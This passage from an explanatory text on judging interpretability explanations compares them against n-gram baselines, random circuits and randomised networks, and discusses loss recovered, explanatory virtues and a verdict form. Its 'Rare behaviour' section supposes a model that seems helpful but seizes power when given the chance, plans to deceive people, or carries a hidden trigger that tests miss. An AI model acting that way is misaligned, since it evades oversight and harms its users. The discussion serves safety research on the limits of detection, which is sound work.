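The fixed rule is the fair baseline, so an approximation of these models should beat its 57% or 44%. Nguyen calls the selected rules descriptive rather than explanatory. Some short pattern in the training text usually agrees with the model, but the rules give no way to predict which one. Selecting the relevant part of the context is a large part of what attention does, so the rules leave out much of what needs explaining.

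Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, removed the selection. They fitted one linear formula to each of about 1,400 saved models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The formula predicts a word's log-probability from how common the word is, its 5-gram probability, and how similar its meaning is to the context. It explained 86–98% of the variance early in training. That share later fell but stayed above half, even for the largest models.

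The fit fell most in the largest models, when they were already outperforming smaller ones on standard benchmarks. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) reports a similar trend. The correlation with 5-gram scores was 0.57 for a 70-million-parameter Pythia model and 0.44 for a 2.8-billion-parameter one. The n-gram baseline is therefore hardest to beat on small models, which are also the ones researchers most often try to approximate by hand.

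In the toy model, the trivial baseline is the bigram rule alone. On "A B … A" it favours B over C by 0.2, so its top answer matches the model's. On "A C … A" the model and the two-rule program both switch to C, but the bigram rule still gives B. If a test set contained only inputs like the first, adding the copying rule would not improve agreement with the model's top answers.

### Random circuits of the same size

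The natural baseline for a circuit is a random set of connections. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) drew 100 random circuits to test statistically whether the published circuit was closer to the model than at least 90% of all such random circuits. To pass at the usual 5% significance level, the published circuit has to be closer than at least 96 of the 100.

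Four published circuits easily passed a test against random circuits. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small beat random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. The Python documentation circuit and an induction circuit, both from small transformers, beat random circuits containing 30% of their models' connections.

Shi and colleagues also wrote three stricter tests, which describe what a perfect circuit would do:

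- **Equivalence:** on a random input, the circuit and the model are about equally likely to do better.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains is unrelated to the model's.
- **Minimality:** no connection in the circuit is unnecessary.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled from code | Pass | Pass | Pass |
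| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the data didn't rule the property out, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a faulty circuit would pass. The failures are more informative. Together with the comparisons to random circuits, they indicate that these circuits do much better than chance but fall well short of fully explaining the task.

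Beating random circuits is an easy test to pass. All 75 of the copying circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted from Pythia models beat all 100 random circuits with the same number of connections, even though some of the extracted circuits had a KL divergence from the model as high as 0.7 nats. In a network with tens of thousands of connections, a small random set will rarely link the input to the output in a useful way.

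The rival also has to be the same size, as Mahale (2026) found in a preregistered study, *Explanation Multiplicity*. Mahale searched for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of published settings, such as the kind of ablation and the measure of agreement, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. Mahale then converted each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator, covering which layers contribute most and how many components the circuit includes.

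The statements differed for 73% of pairs. The most common statement (41% of the total) attributed the behaviour to many components in early layers, and the second most common (28%) to a few components in late layers.

When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the statements differed for 27% of real pairs and 42% of random ones, so the real circuits were more consistent than chance. They had seemed less consistent than chance when compared with random circuits of the same mix of sizes, which gave different statements for only 68% of pairs. That comparison was misleading because any random circuit with 1,000 connections or more touches every head and MLP layer, and so always produces the same statement. Even with circuits of equal size, two competent analysts could still easily reach opposite conclusions. Mahale tested one model and one task.

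A third kind of rival is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics falsely detected social emotions in a dead salmon. In the paper's own example, a simple classifier applied to a language model with random weights could still predict better than chance whether film reviews were positive. Repeating the analysis on twenty randomised copies of the network is enough for a test at the 5% level, because a real result that beats all of them has a p-value of 1/21.

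Trained replacements need the same treatment. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders with nearly random feature directions sometimes preserved the model's predictions better than fully trained ones.

### What each added piece contributes

An approximation can beat its rivals and still carry parts that do nothing. Recording the gain from each part prevents us from mistaking a long explanation for a thorough one. For the toy model on "A B … A", the record looks like this:

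| Version of the program | KL divergence from the model (nats) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.57 | – |
| Bigram rule | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Copying rule added | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Copying rule corrected to the model's strength | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Suppressing rule added | 0.001 | 0.02 |

The order of the changes affects the divergence, as it does the gap in logits. Adding the suppressing rule before correcting the copying rule would raise the divergence from 0.08 to 0.26.

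Gains also need a standard of comparison, because removing any connection from a circuit changes the output a little. In the minimality test, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the path's connections, and record the change in the score. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much removing a useless connection typically changes the score. A connection in the original circuit is unnecessary if removing it changes the score no more than that. The researchers could remove about half the connections in the greater-than circuit and about a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit without making either less faithful.

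### New inputs and interventions

Testing on new inputs prevents us from mistaking a summary of the test set for an account of the model. Nguyen's selected rules can't be meaningfully tested this way, because choosing the rule for a new sentence requires the model's prediction for that sentence. Michaelov and colleagues' formula can be, and its fit was almost the same on held-out words.

That formula can't be tested with interventions on the model, which guard against mistaking a correlation for a mechanism. It predicts how a word's probability changes when someone edits the text, but makes no prediction about edits to an attention head. The same is true of every n-gram rule, so the test that moves the toy model's mark from B to D can't be applied to any of them.

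### The scale of precision

How closely an explanation must agree with a network depends on the precision we want from it. Vaintrob argues in *Dmitry's Koan* that we can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. At the coarse extreme, tables of three- and four-token sequences account for most of the improvement in loss between an untrained transformer and a large modern one, but they predict text worse than a very small transformer. At the fine extreme, an explanation would have to account for every accident of training, including noise in the data and the order of the examples.

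Vaintrob also rejects the compromise of explaining whatever improves predictions on text the model hasn't seen. Suppose fans share a passage from an obscure novel a few dozen times online. Copies will turn up in both the training and the test data, so a circuit that memorises the passage will improve predictions on the test data. A large model may contain vast numbers of these circuits, and it would be better to note that they exist than to describe each one.

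The alternative is to pick a level of loss and state it. A gap in nats means little to most people, so *Dmitry's Koan* proposes expressing the lost performance by naming a weaker model that performs equally well. For example, a report could say that an interpretation of one generation of a model performs as well as an earlier generation.

Nguyen's results allow a worked example. Three transformers, each trained once on TinyStories, had these losses on new stories:

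| Parameters | Loss (nats) | Loss recovered, treated as an approximation of the largest |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 1.43 | 97.7% |
| 420 million | 1.28 | 99.3% |
| 1.4 billion | 1.22 | 100% |

The last column uses a uniform guess as the baseline. An approximation of the largest model that recovered 97.7% of the loss would be only as good as a model with about a ninth of the parameters, although the percentage makes it sound nearly complete. Because all three models saw the same text once, the smaller model also used roughly a ninth of the training compute. Reporting the equivalent model size or compute seems much more honest than reporting only the percentage.

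Some models, like the toy program, can lower their loss just by scaling up their logits, which can distort the comparison. The comparison can also miss differences in ability between systems with the same loss. For example, an approximation with no copying rule might match the average loss of the 160-million-parameter model and still fail on every repeated name.

Vaintrob also suggests degrading the model itself to the chosen loss. A sampling procedure makes random changes to the weights, keeping them close to their trained values, until the loss rises to the target. In theory, specialised circuits that contribute little to performance disappear first, so a finding that still holds in the degraded model is probably about something general. No experiments yet show that the procedure removes those circuits first.

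### Rare behaviour

An explanation that recovers nearly all the loss may also miss the few inputs that matter most. Suppose a model behaves as a helpful assistant except when it has a real chance to seize power. The explanation "it behaves as a helpful assistant" would recover 100% of the loss on ordinary text but be disastrously wrong when the model had that chance.

The arithmetic supports this objection. If an approximation misses a behaviour that occurs on one token in a million, and loses 10 nats each time, its average loss rises by 0.00001 nats. No published measurement could detect that. A test set needs about three million tokens to have a 95% chance of including the behaviour even once, and if the behaviour depends on a situation that never arises in the test data, no number of tokens is enough. The objection is much weaker if the approximation permanently replaces the model, because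 the replacement lacks the dangerous behaviour too, but hardly anyone proposes doing this with a capable model.

Defenders of loss recovered reply that an explanation covering 99.9% of the loss would have to describe nearly everything that training built into the model, provided that people can understand the explanation and it passes a test of mechanism, such as causal scrubbing, on the training distribution. They argue that a model planning to deceive people would probably reason about doing so on a good share of its inputs, so the explanation would include the machinery for it. They accept that the missing 0.1% could still be the part that matters, or that someone could have planted a behaviour by other means, and they say nobody should use loss recovered as a safety certificate.

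We can test the reply by adding a fourth head to the toy model. This head outputs zero unless the token Z appears, in which case it adds 10 to D's logit. If Z never occurs in the data, the head outputs zero on every input. Causal scrubbing then replaces one zero with another, so the hypothesis that the head is irrelevant gets a perfect score. The reply therefore fails for a mechanism whose trigger never appears in the data.

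It does better for mechanisms that run all the time, but even these can be hard to notice. For example, the hand-built indirect-object circuit left out heads that carry information about the object.

The fourth head would be easy to find from the weights by computing the most it could add to any logit, which is 10. Compact proofs treat unexplained parts this way, but so far the method works only in very small models. For a real language model, a high score on sampled text is evidence about typical behaviour, but it can't support a claim that the model never does something.

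### Explanatory virtues

Philosophers of science have long discussed how to choose between theories that fit the same data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, apply their work to interpretability. To qualify as mechanistic at all, an explanation has to be about the model itself, refer to real parts of it, give a step-by-step causal account, and make predictions that could turn out false. The virtues then help to choose among explanations that qualify:

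| Virtue | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The observed data are probable if the explanation is true |
| Precision | The explanation makes narrow predictions and so rules a lot out |
| Unification | It connects observations that seemed separate |
| Consistency | It doesn't contradict itself |
| Simplicity | It has few parts, a short description, or a short program that generates it |
| Fruitfulness | It predicts data that nobody had when they wrote it |
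| Being hard to vary | No small change would improve its balance of accuracy and simplicity |
| Lawfulness | It appeals to general principles about neural networks |

They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important for choosing between explanations.

Some of the virtues have formulas. The benefit of explaining several observations together, which they call co-explanation, is

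co-explanation = log( P(all the data | E) / product of P(each observation | E) )

Suppose an explanation E gives even odds that a head copies, but implies that it copies either on every input or on none. Under E, the probability that it copies on two given inputs is ½. Multiplying the separate probabilities gives ¼, half the joint probability, so the co-explanation is one bit.

An explanation is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

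log P(data | E) − complexity of E

This is another form of the gain-per-piece check, and it resembles surprise accounting. In the toy example, the suppressing rule lowers the KL divergence by 0.02 nats, or about 0.03 bits, per input. If the rule takes 20 bits to write down, it saves that many bits after about 700 inputs like this one. With enough data, any real improvement saves more bits than it takes to write down, even a rule for one passage from an obscure novel. So we can't use the formula to choose the scale of precision.

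Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the virtues to compare four methods. Clustering similar inputs or activations does worst because it gives no causal account, though it is simple and testable. Sparse autoencoders do well on accuracy and reuse the same features across inputs, but some features barely affect the output and so act as free parameters. Circuits are causal and testable, but researchers usually find them one task at a time, with little to connect them and no general laws about which circuits to expect. Compact proofs do best because they reward accuracy and simplicity directly and usually need a causal explanation to give a useful bound.

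That ranking orders the methods by what they take into account, not by the results they have produced. A compact proof only evaluates an explanation that someone has already found by other means.

The virtues may also leave explanations tied, as small size did for the XOR networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two minimal explanations are mirror images of each other, so we couldn't choose between them by simplicity.

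### Full or partial understanding

Some researchers think that a network implements one particular algorithm and that the goal is to recover it. On this view, a partial explanation is a step towards recovering that algorithm. Rare behaviour is a strong argument for this view, because ruling out a behaviour requires accounting for everything that could produce it. Mahale's result is another, because fragments that change with the analyst's settings are unreliable to build on.

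Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that there is no single correct way to divide a network into parts, just as there is no single correct level in biology, where researchers study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules. A neuron's firing can be a basic step in one explanation, while another explains the firing itself in terms of ion channels. They would judge a division of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the task at hand. A partial explanation can support all three, whereas a complete one might be useless to people because they can follow only a handful of interacting parts at once.

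The two sides are closer than they sound. As the dead-salmon paper points out, someone who believes in a single true algorithm still needs evidence that distinguishes it from the alternatives, and the usual tests don't provide it. A pragmatist who measures only usefulness can be fooled by a method that would have looked just as useful on a random network.

Whether a partial explanation is meaningful depends in practice on its purpose, so the purpose should be stated first. Otherwise, success at one task can be mistaken for general understanding. Someone who wants to change which name GPT-2 small outputs can work with an explanation of a few attention heads. An auditor needs an explanation that a second analyst would also reach, and Mahale's circuits fall well short of that. Someone who wants to show that a model will never sabotage its users needs close to a full explanation, or a worst-case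 bound on the effects of everything left unexplained. Partial explanations are already useful for changing outputs, but it would be a mistake to offer them as proof that a model won't sabotage its users.

### A verdict form

Five entries are enough to judge most published explanations. Here they are for three examples:

| | Two-rule program for the toy model | Hand-built indirect-object circuit | Nguyen's selected n-gram rules |
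|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | The model favours B because of bigram scores and copying | 26 heads find the name that isn't repeated | Some short pattern in the training text gives the model's top answer |
| **Scope** | Inputs with one earlier A | Fixed sentence templates with two names, one repeated | New children's stories, one 160-million-parameter model |
| **Measure** | KL divergence of 0.08 nats | Same choice of name as the model on 98.8% of prompts | Same top answer on 79% of tokens |
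| **Baseline** | Bigram rule alone, 0.30 nats | "Output the name that occurs once", 99.1% | One fixed rule, 57% |
| **Largest unexplained part** | Two thirds of the copying head's effect | Most of the model's errors, including the influence of the object | How the model selects the relevant part of the context |

The claim should be specific enough that a test could show it to be wrong, and the baseline should be the best alternative that requires no knowledge of the model's internals. If the baseline does as well as the explanation, match accuracy can't support the claim, and the evidence has to come from interventions. In the case of the indirect-object circuit, the baseline does as well, but interventions support the claim about the heads.

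Authors most often leave out the last entry. It limits how the explanation can be used, because the two-rule program can be trusted to predict which token the model copies but not how confident the model will be.
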